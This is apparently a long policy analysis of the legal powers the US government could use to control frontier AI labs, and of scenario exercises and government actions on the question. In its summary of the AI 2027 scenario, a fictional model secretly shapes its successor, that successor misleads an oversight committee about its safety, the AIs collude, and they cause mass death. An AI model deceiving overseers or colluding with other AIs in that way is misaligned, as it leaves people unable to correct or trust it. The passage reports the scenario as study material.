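The DPA began in 1950 as a Korean War law with seven parts, one of which let the president requisition property. Congress let that part lapse in June 1953 (Nicastro 2024, testimony for the Congressional Research Service). The three surviving parts cover orders to companies, financial support for industry, and various other powers, including the power to demand information.

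The least controversial power in the Defense Production Act lets the government move its order to the front of a company's queue. An AI lab would have to give officials the same model as other customers, only sooner. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls these broader powers largely untested. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

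The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways an aggressive president could try to turn these powers into a partial licensing system. Officials could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute thought either move unlikely. Even during the pandemic, officials used priority orders for the law's traditional purpose of increasing supply, in that case of masks and ventilators, and not to stop production.

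Lawyers disagree most about whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't already make. The question became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic over its limits on military use. Rozenshtein writes that if the government demanded the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

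If the government instead ordered Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, that would be much closer to demanding a new product. Federal regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can compel new products anyway. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for sweeping executive powers, supports his reading. So does a New York magistrate judge's refusal in 2016 to order Apple to write software to unlock iPhones for the FBI, although that case involved a much vaguer statute.

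The DPA's priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the president could use it to order a lab to perform a contract but not to stop the lab's researchers from resigning.

The power to demand information is easier to use. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rule. The rule's permanent duty to report was unusual, because the government had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of an industry and had last surveyed AI in 1994. The Institute for Law & AI nevertheless found the published arguments against the rule legally dubious. Nobody had sued when the institute wrote, and President Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the reason to sue.

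Another provision, section 708, which has attracted less attention than it deserves, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits for carrying them out. Labs could use it to share safety information, or to agree to pause larger training runs or limit their pace. Fear of antitrust law is one reason labs have not cooperated more closely.

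The government can also use the DPA to pay companies, and it often does. In October 2026 Trump invoked this power for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion for the DPA. Officials could attach security or reporting conditions to any DPA money paid to AI companies.

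Most of the act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, as it must do periodically. The last full extension ran to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September that extended the deadline to the current date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress has let the act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Four provisions have no expiry date, including section 708 and the legal basis for reviewing foreign investment.

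A bill to renew the act until 2031 would also narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president could use the power over orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August. The new condition would restrain presidents only modestly, because they declare national emergencies freely.

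### Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it. Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

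Commerce restricted Fable 5 through such a letter on 12 June 2026, the first it had aimed at an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had needed to review the letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

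Whether the order was legal depends on what counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Commerce might reply that rivals can train their own models on millions of answers from Anthropic's model. The essay finds this unpersuasive, because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

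In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it doubted that existing law covered such access. A narrower approach would control only particular answers. An article in Just Security describes tests of whether public models could produce information that arms-export rules would restrict, and argues that a missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. This argument could more easily justify filtering some answers than banning all foreign users.

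Export controls generally don't apply to software already published for anyone to use, so they offer little control over a model with freely available weights. They also don't give the government a copy of a model or the power to halt training. A strict rule on weights can still hurt a lab badly, because it would bar the lab's foreign researchers from its most important work. Rozenshtein notes that the lab might need some of those researchers to fix the problem that worried officials.

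The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law behind most US sanctions, lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions that involve foreign interests. The president could use it to stop a lab from serving certain foreign customers or taking their money. It is a poor basis for controlling what an American lab does at home, and an amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts would probably reject the act as authority for making American companies submit models for vetting, and the DPA is an unlikely basis too.

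### Purchases, foreign investors and secrecy

The government has the most legal freedom when it acts as a customer. It can ask for almost any terms, and a lab can decline the contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed that, within 180 days, its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Such a demand puts little financial pressure on the largest labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts Anthropic's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million in total and its annualized revenue in May at more than $47 billion, so the whole contract was worth at most about 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue.

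Two supply-chain statutes let officials do more than decline to buy from a company. One allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and the other gives agency heads a similar power over technology purchases. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic. A California court struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The California court also cancelled an instruction that defence contractors stop all business with the company. The statutes therefore seem to let the government protect its own systems but not organise a boycott of a lab, though litigation continues.

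Foreign-investment review applies when an overseas buyer wants control of an American company, or in some cases a smaller stake in a firm with sensitive technology. An interagency committee can impose conditions, and the president can block the deal. In 2025 the government used this process to obtain a golden share in US Steel as a condition of a Japanese takeover. A lab that wants money from a Gulf sovereign fund might face similar demands, but the review would not apply to a lab with only American investors. The Institute for Law & AI ranks it among the less promising powers for that sort of oversight.

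The secrecy laws are narrower than commonly thought. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The act would cover a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb, but not the algorithms that trained the model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the act as a precedent for a new law on AI research, which Congress would have to pass.

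The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office, at the request of a defence agency, forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application. The order lasts up to a year, the office can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Frontier labs keep much of their most valuable knowledge as trade secrets rather than applying for patents, so this law would not cover most of what officials would want to protect.

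### Constitutional limits

The leading case on presidential seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, holding that the president had no power of his own to take private property for this purpose and that Congress had not given him one. The DPA then still included a requisition power, but Truman's lawyers called its procedures too cumbersome for the crisis.

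Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion gave later courts their usual method for such disputes. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has rejected it. If Congress has been silent, the answer depends on the circumstances. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes.

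Congress can authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause then requires "just compensation", usually the market value of what the owner lost, regardless of what the government gained. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. A lab's confidential model weights would probably qualify.

Claims about free speech are less settled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code that people read as speech but did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights are more like object code, though neither ruling binds other courts. Rozenshtein suggests that training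 a model may involve editorial choices, in which case forcing a lab to remove its safeguards would compel it to express values it rejects.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for model releases to survive a free-speech challenge if Congress creates it and gives applicants fair procedures. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend because it would prevent people from publishing their ideas, which courts allow only if the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

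### A worked example: the weights and the training run

Suppose the president orders a private lab to give the Defense Department a copy of its newest model's weights by Friday and to halt training of its next model, which intelligence agencies think could do AI research by itself. The lab refuses to sell the weights and wants to finish the training run.

To obtain the weights, the government would probably cite the DPA's power to compel acceptance of a contract, with its allocation power as a second argument. It might also cite a section of the 1948 Selective Service Act, still in force, that lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders. That section covers only goods whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, and a general-purpose model hardly fits that description. No statute plainly allows the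 president to ban a training run, so the best available argument for the halt would be that the government can order the lab to devote its computers to defence work first. Lawyers might also cite the president's constitutional duty to defend the country.

The lab faces criminal penalties if it ignores a valid DPA order. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies the act, thinks Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and immediately asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. But complying even under protest would give away most of what the lab wanted to protect. Truman could return the steel mills, but nobody can be sure that an agency has deleted every copy of a file, so the lab would need to reach a judge before Friday.

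The judge would first ask whether the harm is irreparable and whether the lab is likely to win. A transfer of the weights can't be undone, which helps the lab on the first question. The second depends partly on whether weights are an "item" the lab supplies. A lab that sells only access has a good argument that they are not, but the argument is weaker for a lab that already installs its model on classified networks, since the government could say it wants more of the same product. The lab would also cite *Youngstown* and the lapse of the DPA's requisition power in 1953, arguing that Congress withdrew the authority the president is claiming. The government would answer that Congress kept the power to compel contracts, and would offer classified evidence of the danger. Judges often defer to such evidence, but in *Youngstown* they ruled against a president during a war.

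On this analysis, the demand for weights would be a close case, and the legal case for the halt would be weaker. An order that reserved computers for defence and then left them idle would look like a disguised ban. The result might change if Congress had declared war or passed even a short statute on AI emergencies.

If the lab won, it would keep its weights and resume training, and there would be little to compensate. If it lost, it could sue for payment, and the amount would depend mainly on what the government did with its copy of the weights. If that copy stayed on a military network, the lab would still have its own copy and its customers, so a court might award something like a licence fee. If officials gave the weights to rival labs in a merged national project, they would destroy the secrecy that made the weights valuable, and the claim could approach the model's full commercial value.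 Taking over the entire lab would cost the government even more. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a laundry taken over by the army during the Second World War was entitled to payment for lost customers as well as for the use of the building.

The lab would probably get less compensation for the halted run. Courts decide whether a restriction amounts to a taking by weighing its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. A three-month pause for safety testing would be easier to defend, although the lab could lose a lot of money if the delay ended its lead.

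Congress could reduce in advance the compensation the government would owe labs for taking their model weights. In *Monsanto*, the company could claim compensation for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules. If a statute required labs to deposit a copy of their weights to get a licence, labs that accepted the licence would have a weaker claim. Later cases leave it unclear how far this exception extends.

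### Which forms of control are legally cheap

Lawyers broadly agree that existing law lets officials buy models, pay for data centres, request tests and sponsor agreements between labs. They also generally agree that full ownership, mandatory licences for training and secrecy rules for AI research would need an act of Congress. They disagree about whether the government can force a lab to supply something new, whether remote use of a model is an export, and how far training a model counts as speech. No court has issued a final ruling on any of these questions for a frontier model.

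Legal uncertainty tends to favour the government, because a lab that might win after months of litigation can lose its customers in a week. Baker observes that a power the government might have can give it enough leverage to get a result without using that power. The Center for American Progress argues that this happened soon after the June order, when OpenAI "voluntarily" limited the release of GPT-5.6 until the administration approved a broader launch. *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) likewise describes oversight growing through existing powers and informal coordination. This kind of pressure takes officials little effort, but the next administration can easily drop it, and it works best on labs that care about their relationship with Washington.

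A willing lab could agree in an ordinary contract to everything that the forecasters' test for a government-led project requires, and several labs could cooperate under section 708 with protection from antitrust suits. The president would need money from Congress to do this on a large scale, but probably wouldn't need new power over the companies.

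## Scenarios and crisis exercises

Existing law gives officials a good deal of discretion, and how they use it in a crisis will depend on what they know and how much time they have. Scenarios and exercises are ways to explore this in advance. A written scenario describes an imagined future in detail, with dates. In an exercise, people play officials or company leaders and decide what to do as events unfold.

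### Control by contract

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his team drew on trends in AI progress, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and competes with a Chinese company called DeepCent.

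The US government starts out as a customer of OpenBrain, and in late 2026 the Pentagon quietly buys more of the company's services for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In early 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model whose thousands of copies can find and exploit software weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalising the company, and a staffer drafts a memo with options that run from business as usual to a full takeover. The president listens to advisers from the technology industry, who say that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract.

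China then steals Agent-2's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. In August officials order the company to cut back its internet connections and wiretap its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. Officials also plan to use the DPA, if the American lead shrinks, to take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

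In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government officials. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs down after employees protest.

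Up to this point the government has acted through a contract the company already held, tightening the terms after each shock, and has not bought shares or seized offices. Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of Chinese espionage to help trigger the Project. In *AI 2027* the theft leads only to guards and security clearances, while the committee results from fear of the AI itself, of OpenBrain's power and of job losses.

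AI 2027 depends on the White House acting almost alone. In early 2027, only about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts fail to stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. The disputes of 2026 partly support this. Courts ruled on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, and one ruled against the government, but they took months, while the decisive events in the scenario take weeks. The scenario was less accurate in making the leading lab so anxious to please the White House, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court.

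### Who holds control in the two endings

The story splits when the Oversight Committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then gives the committee misleading evidence that it is safe and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The committee remains in place but approves whatever Agent-5 recommends. The American and Chinese AIs eventually make a deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

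In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, outside researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain loses most of its lead. To win it back, the president uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* calls this a form of soft nationalisation. It works only because the other companies' leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments for their computers, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the chief executives resisted, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", which is consistent with the lapse of the DPA's requisition power. In this story the act mainly gives legal form to a deal the companies have already accepted.

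The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Any member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest. *AI 2027* leaves open whether this group eventually gives its power back to Congress and the public or keeps it for good. Its authors told Lawfare that nobody controls the AIs in the first ending and the committee controls them in the second. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it readable, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the committee's rule "could still fairly be described as technofeudalism".

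Forecasters could disagree about whether even this ending, in which American labs merge, counts as a government-led project. Their test requires the government to decide when training starts and stops, and a committee split about evenly between officials and executives leaves that unclear.

### What the writers changed later

The published revisions mostly concern timing. In July 2025 the team moved its median date for an AI that can do all of a lab's coding to about a year and a half later. In November it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, though its median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first part of the story with events and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group expected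 the run-up to superintelligence to last from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The delay matters politically because the original story keeps one president in office through all the important decisions. On the later dates, a new president would take office during the run-up, in January 2029, and might inherit a committee that someone else had set up, or find none.

Alexander's expectations about the form of state control have held up fairly well so far. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he predicted that AI that had mastered cyberwarfare would put governments under intense pressure to step in. He expected them to stop short of full nationalisation and treat AI labs like uranium miners and other sensitive industries. In 2026, AI's hacking ability prompted both the voluntary testing scheme and the restriction on Fable 5, and the labs stayed private.

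A scenario's starting assumptions affect the state's role as much as its dates do. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variant of the same story, puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, which its writers thought was closer to the real situation at the start of 2026. In the original, the president can see which company should get the other companies' computers. With three companies almost level, he would have to choose one, and the other two would have much better reasons to sue.

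### RAND's crisis games

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. According to RAND, a player acting as the National Security Advisor leads the meeting, and the players discuss courses of action that their staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

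The players mostly looked for ways to help. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and they suggested giving labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to build its own understanding of frontier AI and create a framework for working with the companies as the technology grew more powerful. That framework is the closest thing to state control in RAND's published takeaways, which include no proposal to buy, merge or compel a lab.

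This is only weak evidence that real officials would leave the labs alone. The imaginary company had come to Washington asking for help, so nobody needed to force it to do anything. A request for public money would also give officials an opportunity to demand security rules, a say in decisions or a copy of the model. Those demands could bring the project much closer to being government-led without being called nationalisation.

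Predd and colleagues explain more fully what the recommendations depended on. Players had to judge whether to believe the company's announcement and the 12-month Chinese schedule. They disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, and took options that might destabilise relations with China more seriously. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players' estimates of how much time was left depended on what they meant by "AGI".

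People who had read the same briefing reached different conclusions because they held different beliefs that the briefing could not settle. A forecast of what Washington will do therefore depends partly on who will be making the decisions. Girven, writing for the same RAND initiative, says that even experienced policymakers struggled, and that the runs showed a need for credible technical verification. The classified benchmarks in the June 2026 testing scheme partly meet that need, since they let officials check some of what a lab tells them.

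RAND has used the same format for other crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. None of the three scenarios opens with a lab refusing a government demand, although that is how the most serious American confrontation of 2026 began. The format is also poorly suited to such a dispute, because everyone plays a member of the Principals Committee and no player can sue, lobby or resign on the company's behalf.

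### Games and scenarios with other designs

Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI, has players act for technology companies as well as governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between players were destabilising, and cybersecurity was often critical. Players kept reaching international agreements but had trouble making them last. Sudden crises could change the course of a game. The lesson most relevant to state control is that corporate and national interests were hard to align, a conflict that RAND's format leaves out. These findings come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, so they are more useful as a list of recurring problems than as a measure of how often each occurs.

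In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the five futures participants considered: AI progress stalls; AI stops short of AGI but leaves society vulnerable; several actors control rival superintelligences; one actor controls the only superintelligence; or nobody can control superintelligence.

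The scenarios vary the number of leading developers and the distance between them, but don't separately consider whether a company or a state is in charge. The recommendations cover both cases, with safeguards against capture by a chief executive, by a political or military leader, and by a single country. Under them, nobody would develop AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable, and systems above certain thresholds would need prior authorisation. These measures would license development without changing who owns the developers. The emphasis on international agreement is natural for Canada, which has no authority over the leading American and Chinese labs and would gain little from a debate about nationalising them.

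*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. CFG is a European think tank that writes mainly for policymakers. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor dominates. In one ending, a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. In another, AI plateaus, defence analysts decide that it offers no decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. Officials who believed those analysts would have little reason to take over a lab.

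The method behind these scenarios is unusually transparent. CFG chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 possible combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One question asks whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to beat each other. Investing more than $10 billion, nationalising companies or forming a far-reaching partnership would each count, so the scenarios don't distinguish a government takeover from a large subsidy. CFG also discarded every combination that included such a contest but not AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because it thought governments probably wouldn't treat AI as a security priority until such AI existed. That may be right, but CFG assumed it when building the scenarios, so they aren't evidence for it.

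### What this evidence can and cannot support

Scenarios and games are good for finding decisions that people had overlooked. *AI 2027* had to explain why five rich companies would hand over their computers in a merger, which showed that the merger needed the companies' consent. RAND's players discovered that they could not choose a policy until they knew whether a company's claim was true. Neither finding depends on the rest of the scenario coming true.

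Scenarios and exercises can't show how likely a takeover is. Every run of Two Moonshots contained a Chinese crash programme because RAND wrote one into the script, so the runs can't show whether one will happen. Six runs might show how a certain sort of participant reacts to such a programme, but people may be bolder or more cautious when nothing real is at stake. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a story reaches a merged national project in six steps, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. But governments might reach the same place by a route that nobody wrote down, so a takeover could be more likely than any particular story.

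The studies also borrow from one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. CFG consulted the group behind *AI 2027* while writing its scenarios, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite that story as an example of the method. Many participants come from the same small circle of AI researchers, security officials and think tanks, where the idea of rapid progress to superintelligence is familiar. Budget officials or trade unionists might worry first about debt or jobs and want the state to control different things.

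Scenario writers have recently begun to use scenarios to test policies as well as to predict events. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China are extremely open with each other about AI research, to prevent a race. According to Lawfare, the group uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for describing in detail how a proposal would work in order to find its weak points. An advocate of a national AGI project could do the same, starting with what would happen if a leading lab refused to take part.

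## What the US government has done since 2023

By 2026, when US officials had to respond to real dangerous models rather than scenarios, two administrations had tried reporting rules, testing agreements and a national programme of their own. Government control did not increase steadily. President Trump abolished the only binding federal rule on frontier AI in January 2025, but less than seventeen months later his administration blocked a model outright, which went much further than that rule ever had.

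### The reporting rule and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was building a very large AI model or showed it intended to. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to describe their training plans, say who held the finished weights and explain how they protected those weights. Companies also had to report the results of safety tests, including any on whether a model could help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, a company only had to report tests it had chosen to run.

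The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps), and to models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. Anyone with a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and capacity. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the main model threshold in about eleven and a half days. A cluster a tenth as big would take about four months and would not itself have to be reported, though its owner would still have to report the model. If companies reported honestly, officials would have a fairly complete picture of where the next frontier model could appear.

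The Commerce Department first gathered this information through a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to confirm for seven quarters that nothing had changed. Officials justified the rule by citing the needs of the defence industry. They wanted to know which models existed and how reliable and secure they were, so that they could decide whether to stimulate the development of particular kinds. Neither the survey nor the proposed rule gave anyone the power to stop a training run.

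Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he did so on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 entries, and the introduction criticizes policies on diversity, immigration and climate but does not discuss AI. The proposed Commerce rule lost its basis, but in March 2025 Trump told Congress that an older national emergency over foreign hackers remained in force. Biden had relied on that emergency to demand information about foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud services, so a later president could revive that requirement without declaring a new one.

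### Manhattan Project language

Two months before the repeal, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had asked for something far more ambitious. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many writers would call superintelligence.

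The proposed programme looks less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. Congress would let the executive sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which could stay private. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders, so that suppliers filled orders for them before almost all others. The recommendation does not specify who would decide when training started and stopped, so it is unclear whether the programme would meet the forecasters' test for a government-led project.

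All twelve commissioners approved the report, but Congress did not create an AGI programme. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the commissioners had thought hard about such a programme, because the report contained 32 recommendations on subjects as varied as online shopping duties and Taiwan, and only one of the year's six hearings was mainly about emerging technologies.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead focused on helping companies build faster. Most of its 90 or so policy actions were meant to do this, through fewer rules, quicker permits for data centres and encouragement for models with freely available weights. But two recommendations brought the state closer to the labs. The plan called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that had been Biden's AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national-security risks.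 It also called for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements would give officials voluntary access to computing power that they might otherwise have to seek under the DPA.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison as the commission, invoking the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, ExecutiveGov reported. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, but the programme is more modest. The Energy Department will link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI can speed up research, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The programme gives the department no authority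 over private labs, but it would give government staff practice in building scientific models on their own machines, which a government lab would need if it ever took over an AGI project.

### Bills that mention nationalisation

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a model without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not create a licensing system. But the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight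 that covers licensing within 360 days.

The word "nationalization" appears once, in a list of the programme's tasks. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The clause would not authorise officials to use those options. It could apply sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because the senators' definition would include any system that matched people at most tasks, could work by itself for long periods, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escaped human control. Aschenbrenner and many others would call that AGI.

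Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the idea in a much larger discussion draft. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) presented the draft on 18 March as a way to write a Trump executive order on AI into law. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a hostile review, reports that the draft runs to nearly 300 pages and would direct the Energy Department to study nationalisation. The Cairo Review quotes a phrase from the draft that appears word for word in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, so Blackburn probably borrowed the clause.

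Blackburn had been working with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), which is a faint sign of presidential interest in nationalisation. Axios' source expected a long negotiation over the text, which also covers chatbots, children's online safety and the liability of internet platforms. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026.

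### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), Claude was the first AI model authorised to run on classified networks. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then blacklisted the company instead.

Forcing a company to sell implies that the armed forces need its product, while blacklisting it implies that they are safer without it. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over sovereignty and expects the state to stop tolerating a supplier's veto once a model becomes indispensable. Claude evidently was not indispensable in early 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Officials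 who can turn to a rival lab have little reason to take one over, so competition may be one of the labs' better protections.

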